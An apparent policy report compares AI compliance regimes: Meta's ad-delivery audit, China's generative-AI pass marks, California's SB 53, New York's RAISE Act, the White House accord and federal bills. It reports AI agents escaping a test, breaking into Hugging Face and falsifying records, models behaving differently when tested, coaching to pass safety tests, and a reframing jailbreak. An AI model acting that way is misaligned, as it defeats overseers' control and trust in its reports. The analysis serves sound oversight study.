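Every four months, Meta had to report its results to the Justice Department and to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, but the department had to agree to the choice, and the reviewer had to be a firm that had not already worked on the case for either side.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) explains how the firm checked the first report. Guidehouse invented about 10,000 people with surnames and ZIP codes drawn from US census data, had Meta estimate their race, and compared Meta's estimates with its own. It also created fictional ads and impressions to test Meta's calculation of the gap. Then it used Meta's real totals for each housing ad to recalculate every gap and count how many ads were within the limits, and its results matched Meta's exactly.

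Meta met every target in that first period. Its narrowest margin was 2.4 points, for the share of larger ads with racial gaps of up to 5 points. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, when 95.1% of the larger ads had gaps of up to 10 points for sex and 85.5% did for race, against targets of 91.7% and 81.0%. Guidehouse also verified that Meta complied in the three periods between.

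An exact match gives only limited assurance because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse ran no test ads of its own, so it had little means of checking whether those totals were right. Researchers discovered the omissions in Facebook's Social Science One dataset only by comparing it with a second source.

Guidehouse's fictional data did show how much the result depends on the method of estimating race. Without privacy noise, 54.2% of the fictional ads had a racial gap of no more than 5 points. The share fell to 12.9% when Guidehouse raised the threshold for assigning a race from 50% to 60%. Many of these ads were close to the 5-point limit, which exaggerates the effect. Guidehouse also considered the 50% threshold reasonable and in line with common practice. Still, a racial target means little unless the rule also specifies how to estimate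 race.

Noise also affected the measured gaps. When Meta ran the same fictional data 30 times, the gap for one ad ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 points. On average, though, noise made gaps look larger and the targets harder to meet, so it doesn't seem to have made Meta look better.

Mistakes in estimating individuals' race can work in Meta's favour by making ad delivery look more even than it is. Suppose two groups each make up half the eligible audience, but the first receives 60% of the impressions. If Meta misclassifies a random fifth of each group as the other, it will calculate the first group's share of impressions as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. The true gap between that group's share of impressions and its share of the audience is 10 points, but Meta would report 6. Real errors aren't random, so the bias could be larger or smaller. Guidehouse's checks couldn't measure it because they used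 fictional people, who had no true race to compare with the estimates.

The target was enforceable only because the settlement also set rules for inputs and access. Meta had to count impressions by group, estimate race, keep everything it gave the reviewer, and report how often it misidentified housing ads in samples, since VRS wouldn't apply to any ad it missed. Guidehouse could request any information necessary to verify the targets, and if Meta refused, the dispute could go to the judge. Guidehouse's right to information didn't cover questions outside the targets, such as what VRS cost advertisers.

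The penalties for missing a target were milder, and the settlement set no fine. After one miss, Meta would have had to explain the cause and propose a remedy. After two misses in a row, the parties could begin a dispute process, with at least 60 days of talks before the government could ask the court to act.

### What the targets left out

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying ads, as Ali and colleagues had done to test Facebook. They ran paired copies of real-world ads, one with VRS and one without, and measured who saw them. VRS reduced the gaps, but it also made ads reach fewer people and cost more per person. An advertiser with a fixed budget therefore reached fewer potential tenants or buyers, and Meta passed the cost of compliance on to advertisers.

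They also found several ways Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone. One is to show an ad repeatedly to the same people. If 500 men each see an ad once and 50 women each see it ten times, impressions are evenly split, but ten times as many men as women have seen it.

Meta could also close the gap by leveling down. In the earlier example, women saw the ad 420 times and men saw it 580 times. If Meta stopped showing it to men after 420 times, the gap would disappear, but women would be no better off.

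Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, however many impressions it gets. Suppose Meta ran 1,000 housing ads, 917 with 2,000 impressions each and 83 with a million each. It could meet the target for sex by bringing only the 917 smaller ads within the 10-point limit, leaving about 98% of impressions in ads outside it. Imana and colleagues showed that the settlement permits this, but they did not show that Meta did it.

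The formula can also miss the complete exclusion of a small group. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience and Meta shows the ad to none of them, giving all their impressions to white users, the gap is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 points, which is within the 10-point limit. A limit on the ratio of each group's share of impressions to its share of the eligible audience would catch this, though it would be more sensitive to chance when groups are small.

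A target could fix some of these problems by counting people instead of impressions, giving large ads more weight and setting a minimum reach for each group. Imana and colleagues tried a method based on splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost advertisers less. So the higher cost came from Meta's design, and a fairer audience did not require it.

It is harder to say whether any of this helped people find homes. The Fair Housing Act protects seven characteristics, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. They also use the advertiser's chosen audience as the baseline. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white area, VRS can match that audience perfectly and still leave out most Black renters in the region. The compliance data cover only impressions, so they don't show whether anyone enquired about a flat, got a mortgage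 or moved.

### After June 2026

The agreement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, and the court kept jurisdiction only while it lasted. The latest filing in the Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated in November 2025, dates from January 2023. Apparently, no dispute had reached the judge by November 2025, and neither side had asked for an extension.

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS would continue after that date. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded only two minor edits to Meta's help page on restricted ad categories between 28 June and 1 August. The page still mentioned housing ads, but that doesn't show whether Meta was still adjusting bids.

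If the agreement expired as planned, Meta can weaken VRS or turn it off without breaching the order. The government could still sue over new discrimination, but it would have to prove a violation of the Fair Housing Act rather than just show that Meta missed a target. Outside researchers can keep buying pairs of ads to see whether the gaps return, since that requires no court order and only the access any advertiser has.

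## Numerical pass marks in China's generative AI standard

China has set pass marks for a whole industry, whereas Meta's targets covered one company's housing ads. Before a company offers a chatbot or image generator to the public, regulators expect it to show that at least 90% of a sample of its outputs are free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to leaking trade secrets.

### How a company files a chatbot

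China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in July 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They generally do not cover tools that a company builds only for its own staff. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means nearly every public chatbot.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the process in detail. It is by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. It then sends the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, its user agreement, data labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and a report on its own safety assessment. It also gives officials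 test accounts so they can question the model before the public can.

If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, though some may repeat this process for a long time. The interviewees contradicted one another on details, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests, and the procedure may well have changed since.

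An app that only passes questions to a model someone else has filed needs a lighter registration with the local office. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi (2026), lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, point out in *企业AI备案了吗？* that no public rule specifies how much retraining turns such an app into a new model that needs a full filing.

### What binds in law and in practice

The Interim Measures are binding, but the pass marks come from other documents. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set them out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. TC260 told companies to assess themselves by the document's method when they file. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard with the same main numbers, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025),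 numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

The "T" indicates a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. The 90% pass mark for answers is in the main text, while the pass marks for training data and refusals are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

A company that ignored the pass marks would still need the CAC to accept its filing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes this system as a registration, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators have turned it into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfies them. The interviews in Bit Wise support Sheehan's view, since officials can keep a service offline.

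Regulators may also ask for more than the standard does. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, but the technology company NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* by Bit Wise. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to recommend extra work. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report whose sources said that the CAC wanted 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

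Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. As with Meta's targets, the regulated companies helped to choose the numbers.

### The tests

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Input |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Input |
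| Answers to test questions, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each | At least 90% acceptable | Outcome |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Outcome |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Outcome |

The first two rows are input rules with numerical requirements, which the EU's data rules lack. Other input rules require companies to reject any data source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, record where data came from, update the question bank monthly and maintain at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

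The tests in the last two rows work together. A chatbot that refused every question would produce almost nothing objectionable and could do very well on the 90% test, much as a random hiring tool does well on an impact ratio, but it would fail the 5% limit on refusing permitted questions. Those questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid Chinese politics altogether.

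The outcome rules are easier to enforce than the input rules. An official with a test account can test a model in an afternoon, but needs access to the training data to check it. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data are hard to enforce, and an anonymous Beijing tech worker argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba argued for more controls on outputs and fewer on training data, outside a few red lines such as national security. That would benefit a company short of data, but it is also a fair argument for regulating what officials can observe.

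### How often a failing model passes

A sample of 1,000 answers gives only an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of that kind. If its true rate is 88%, the expected number of acceptable answers is 880, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 10.3

The pass mark of 900 is 20 answers above the model's expected score of 880, or about 1.95 standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, the model would reach the pass mark by chance about 2.6% of the time. The exact binomial calculation gives 2.7%.

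That is a low error rate for one attempt. But the company runs the test itself, and the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts or require the company to report failed ones. The company could draw ten fresh samples and submit the best.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing once | Chance of passing at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 89% | 17% | 84% |
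| 90% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 92% | 99% | Over 99% |

These figures assume a large supply of questions. With the minimum bank of 2,000, each sample covers half the bank, so the result depends less on chance. A model that always handles exactly 1,760 of those questions acceptably would pass a single test about 0.4% of the time. The separate software check also makes a lucky pass less likely if the company draws a new sample for it and the software is as strict as the human graders.

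Regulators could largely remove luck from the test. If they required 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000, a model just below the 90% standard would have about a 5% chance of passing. If they tested 10,000 answers, a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would almost never reach 90% by chance. Test questions are easy to add, but New York can't do the same for a small employer because it can't create more job applicants.

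The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions, two points below the pass mark, passes about 10% of the time.

Lenient grading could distort the result more than chance does, and the graders may work for the company that wants to launch the model. If they mistakenly accept a fifth of the unacceptable answers, the 88% model appears to score 90.4% and passes about 69% of the time.

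### Training to the test

A company can also raise its score by training the model on the test questions. If it teaches the 88% model acceptable answers to a random sixth of the bank, and the model learns nothing more general from them, the expected score is

1/6 + (5/6 × 0.88) = 0.90

The chance of passing rises from 2.7% to about 53%. Training on a third of the question bank raises the expected score to 92% and the chance of passing to at least 99%. The model would still score no better than 88% on new questions.

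The 2025 standard comes close to recommending this. Its optional measures include building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it "to optimize the model", and then testing again. Fixing faults found this way is sensible engineering. The standard has a different name for the bank used in the final assessment, but it does not tell companies to keep the two banks separate. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ from the old ones in more than wording.

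The company can hire an outside tester of its choice, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that practically nobody did. By December 2025, specialised agencies were helping companies to pass the test, Woo reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Such an agency might make a model safer or might only train it to answer the test's questions, and we can't tell which from a higher score on familiar questions.

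The best protection against coaching is the CAC's own testing, which resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The CAC does not publish its questions, so a company can't train on the exact questions in advance. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced these tests, though Bit Wise could not learn to whom. The protection weakens with each round because a company that sees which answers officials reject can correct those and little else. The CAC could prevent this by asking new questions after every rejection.

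### The political criteria

Eight of the 31 risks come under "core socialist values". They include inciting subversion and harming the national image, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover matters such as copyright, privacy, defamation and unreliable advice. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the rest, for a minimum of 1,130. The company chooses the subjects of the remaining 870.

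Woo called this a 2,000-question ideological test. That description captures the emphasis, although as few as 400 of the questions have to concern core socialist values. Both the test of forbidden questions and the keyword list cover only the first 17 risks. Bit Wise concluded that political censorship is the bottom line.

The scoring works the same way whatever the criteria are. A health regulator could replace the questions about subversion with questions about drug doses and keep the samples, pass marks and paired refusal tests. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on the criteria. A chatbot that accurately describes the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 would probably lose marks, while one that changes the subject would not. The CAC would rate the second chatbot as safer, even though it would be less useful to someone who wanted to know what happened.

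Vague criteria also make the measurement less reliable. Two graders can easily agree on whether a model revealed a phone number, but they may not agree on whether an answer "harms the national image". Sampling formulas don't account for such disagreement. A cautious company will tend to have the model refuse such questions, up to the 5% limit.

### Harms that a question bank misses

The 90% mark gives every question equal weight. In a bank of 2,000 with the minimum 50 questions on gender discrimination, a model could fail all 50, answer the rest correctly, and still score 97.5%. An insulting remark about people from one province also counts the same as instructions for an attack. Setting a separate minimum for each risk would fix the first problem, and failing a model outright for certain answers would fix the second.

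Rare failures are harder to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing none. A service with millions of users would produce such answers every day. Testers who search for weaknesses are more useful for finding these failures than a bigger random sample.

Bit Wise found that the draft standard's question tests required no such search. The explainer gives an invented example in which a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests, then repeats the forbidden account when the user asks which "false narratives" foreign media spread. Commercial Chinese chatbots resisted tricks this simple, partly because many end the conversation after a refusal. But the example shows why single-question tests reveal little about how a model behaves in long conversations. They reveal even less about AI agents that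 act on a user's behalf, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards.

The score also applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, meaning the model's direct output before any other processing, while public chatbots usually add filters. One reader of Bit Wise's explainer described DeepSeek starting an answer on a sensitive subject and then deleting it. If a filter did this, the service was stricter than its model. Anyone who downloads an open model and runs it without the filters sees its direct output.

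TC260-003 told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but gave no test for any of these. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

### Filings and enforcement

The pass marks have not stopped companies from launching chatbots. The number of filed services grew from 190 in August 2024 to 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The latest count comes from the CAC (国家网信办) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which also lists 955 registered apps.

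Readers can't tell from the count how many models fall short, because the government publishes only successful filings. They also can't tell whether filed models behave better than unfiled ones. To find out, an independent evaluator would have to ask both groups the same new questions and grade the answers without knowing which models had been filed. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), an overview from a Georgetown University research centre, said it was unclear how far companies racing to release models would follow the standards.

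Public enforcement has mostly targeted harmful content and companies that skipped the process. In late 2025, the authorities reported removing 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted under the title *Didn’t see that one coming…*. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign that prioritized unfiled and unregistered services. Zhu and Lü report that its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, but that total includes other violations.

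Two cases from September 2026 illustrate the penalties. 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of cases on the state news agency's website, includes a Jiangsu company whose two sites relayed questions to several AI models without a security assessment. The company received a warning and an order to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. A Sichuan company lost its mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, because it did not label AI-generated content or meet the assessment rules.

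Neither company was punished for scoring below 90%. The pass mark may still stop low-scoring models during filing, without outsiders seeing it. But models can change after filing, and although the standard calls for a repeat assessment after "important" updates, it doesn't define "important", so a company can decide that an update doesn't count.

On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, described a service's filing as an entry procedure and "not proof of safety", according to *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The bureau also warned companies against buying security equipment they don't use and writing policies they don't follow. If a company can't prove that it carried out a policy, inspectors may treat the policy itself as evidence of mismanagement.

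## California's law, the White House accord and the bills in Congress

Chinese inspectors may count it against a company if it doesn't follow its own policy. California's law for frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is based on a similar idea. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety policy and lets the state seek a fine if they don't follow it.

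In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that would have let the state sue developers over severe harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the state bills that followed, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as focused more on transparency than on liability. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from the office of SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented the bill as the first transparency requirement in the United States for the largest AI companies.

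### What SB 53 requires

California's law covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its model weights, and decides whether a model is safe to release or to use heavily inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must give its reasons and keep the full text for five years. It must also regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

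SB 53 sets input rules. It doesn't require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, give any state agency the right to test a model, or set a maximum risk, though a developer can set one for itself. Suppose a company promises in its framework to get outside testing for any model that solves more than half the problems in a particular hacking test. If it releases a model that scored 60% and nobody outside tested it, the attorney general can prove the breach from the framework and the release report. The attorney general could prove almost nothing if the company had promised outside testing only "where appropriate".

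The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. It also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism may discourage both, since anyone can compare companies' promises.

Employees can report what the published documents leave out. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules partly make up for the lack of an access rule, because these employees already have better access than any auditor. But the rules depend on someone being willing to risk their career. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger also doesn't get this protection.

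Only the attorney general can enforce the reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU's AI Act. The fine would matter little to the biggest developers, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety policy could drive customers away.

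SB 53 is partly meant to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe this approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. The paper acknowledges that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. For now, California relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. Some contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report have since joined AI companies, and one now works at the California office that receives incident reports.

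### Why California did not have to hear about Hugging Face

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". A developer must report such an incident to the emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goyal and colleagues say this duty did not apply when OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face.

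| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | The known harm was far smaller |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
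| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified records |

The fourth kind is the only one that could plausibly fit, because it requires no injury. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than Goyal and colleagues' reading that the law excludes whatever a model does in an evaluation. A test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to make agents falsify their records, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The prosecutor would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would be hard because METR found only minor false entries.

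The company also makes this judgement before any official knows about the incident, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether their hiring tools need an audit. OpenAI's breach became public anyway, but a developer that kept a similar escape secret might never have to defend its reading of the law.

A definition that includes near misses would fix much of this. California could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such an event is fairly easy to recognise, and the report would arrive before a more capable model did the same thing to a hospital. The drawback is that an emergency services office would have to sort through more reports, many of them trivial.

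The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from earlier in 2026, did not require actual harm in its definition of a critical safety incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft's definition left out deception of the developer, which the state laws include. A good definition would include such deception and would not require actual harm.

### New York's RAISE Act

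New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was the provision closest to an outcome rule.

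| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

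The new office is probably New York's most useful addition, because its department already supervises banks and insurers and is used to questioning companies about their risk controls. The shorter deadline also helps, but only for incidents that meet the law's definition. Since both states' definitions generally require actual harm, a repeat in 2027 of the Hugging Face breach might not have to be reported in New York either. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

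### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress.

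Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that no one had announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and said the companies might do more.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

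- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- **Also by 31 January:** "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This goal is clearly a response to the summer's breaches.

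The promise to hire an auditor is a voluntary version of an audit mandate, but the announced commitments don't specify what the auditor may see, what criteria it will apply, whether it will publish anything, or when it must finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and giving the auditor the same chatbot account any customer can buy. The companies will presumably choose and pay these auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The announcement also doesn't specify who decides what the "minimum internal standards" are.

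A company that misses a deadline faces no announced penalty. But California law could make some of these promises enforceable. If a company included the outside audit in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty if it skipped the audit. A company that wanted outsiders to believe its promise could do this now, and also specify what access the auditor would have.

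Trump defended self-policing partly because, he said, frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to get into them. He has a point about the difficulty, though METR's investigators learned a good deal in six days at OpenAI. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued in remarks quoted by Duball that only regulation, "robust legal liability" and an end to the race between developers could reduce the danger.

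### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

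| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must achieve | No binding federal safety standard | Enough to win approval before release | Government safety standards |
| How the government can stop a model | By blocking it as dangerous | By withholding approval | By blocking release or issuing an emergency order |

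The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act.

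The July version combined input rules with an audit mandate. Developers would have had to write risk-management frameworks and model cards (short documents describing a model and its tests) and report incidents. They would also have had to undergo independent audits, and their duties would have varied with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government could have suspended a model's development or deployment.

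The most disputed part concerned state laws. The earlier draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill.

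Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider this version the least prescriptive of the three, because it has no binding federal safety standards. An auditor could report that a developer's safeguards were poor without showing that the developer had missed a required result. The government would then have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to block.

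Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presented it as oversight for "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under such a system, a developer needs a satisfactory evaluation to bring its model to market. Licensing also works as an input rule, since a developer that can't document its tests will struggle to get approval.

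In the September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Schiff said that Congress had to require them at every company, instead of leaving them to those that volunteer.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The outline calls for safety frameworks and incident reports, which are familiar input rules, and adds civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

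The draft adds a mandatory access rule. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The draft also includes an outcome rule, under which models would have to meet government safety standards and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

A further provision has no counterpart in the other two bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

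A limit on what goes into development would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. If CAISI accepted a rule that a company could at most triple its computing power each year, inspectors could check compliance against the company's electricity bills and chip purchases. A limit on capabilities requires a scale to measure them, and a test that one model has nearly mastered can't measure how much better the next model is. But a company could stay within a computing limit and still speed up development by finding more efficient methods, which automated research might do. The two limits would probably work better together.

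Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If Congress had passed the same law in February 2025, most of it would have taken effect in August 2026, just after the Hugging Face breach.

### Approval before release

An approval system can block a model before it does any harm, because the developer has to persuade the regulator first and unclear evidence delays the release. Under SB 53, the developer can release the model as soon as it has published its report, and the state has to find a breach before it can penalize the developer.

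This gives the developer a strong reason to produce good evidence, because it loses sales each week it waits for approval. It also puts a heavy burden on the regulator, which has to decide how much risk is acceptable when the tests are uncertain. The regulator may become too cautious, because it will face public anger if it approves a dangerous model, while few people will notice the benefits lost if it holds back a safe one. A regulator with too few staff may approve models without proper review.

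The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the point about staff in a critique of another federal plan, which would control what the government buys instead of what companies release. It argues that such controls are only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It also suggests that, because there are roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors.

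Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, praised the July FRONTIER Act in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He wants a competitive market of private verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", because he thinks the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. Competition could attract expertise that the government can't afford. But if developers choose their verifiers, they may pick the most lenient. Making a verifier pay when a model it approved causes harm would help with frequent harms. It would help less with a catastrophe expected once in fifty years, since a careless verifier could earn fees for decades before one happened.

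Approval before release, like a pre-release test, would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face breach. The SAFE AI Act's checks before internal use come closer, but these agents escaped during a test, which has to happen before anyone can approve a model. A rule on how securely companies run their tests might have helped. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted in August to add such a rule to the FRONTIER Act.

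### Liability for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for damage after it happens, so nobody has to decide in advance which test score is safe enough. The developer, which usually knows the most about its model, decides which precautions are worth taking.

Suppose a company could spend $3 million a year on more secure testing. This would cut the yearly chance of a breach causing $200 million in damage from 4% to 1%. The expected damage falls by

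(0.04 − 0.01) × $200 million = $6 million

If the company must pay for all the damage it causes, the precaution is worth buying. But if victims can trace and prove only 40% of such breaches, the precaution saves the company an expected 0.4 × $6 million, or $2.4 million, which is less than it costs. Logs and incident reports raise the share that victims can prove, so liability works better alongside input rules.

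Liability is weakest for the largest harms. A company worth $300 billion can't pay for $1 trillion in damage, so it would bear at most 30% of the loss. That still gives it a strong reason to be careful, but too little reason to take precautions against the worst outcomes, and compensation can't help people who have died. Approval before release makes most sense in these cases.

The kind of liability also matters. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence and the industry has few settled practices. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The provision seems meant for victims like Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's test.

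According to Duball, a class action in San Francisco over the breach accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If existing law covers such cases well, Congress has less need to change it. But a lawsuit can take years, and companies don't know how courts will rule. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

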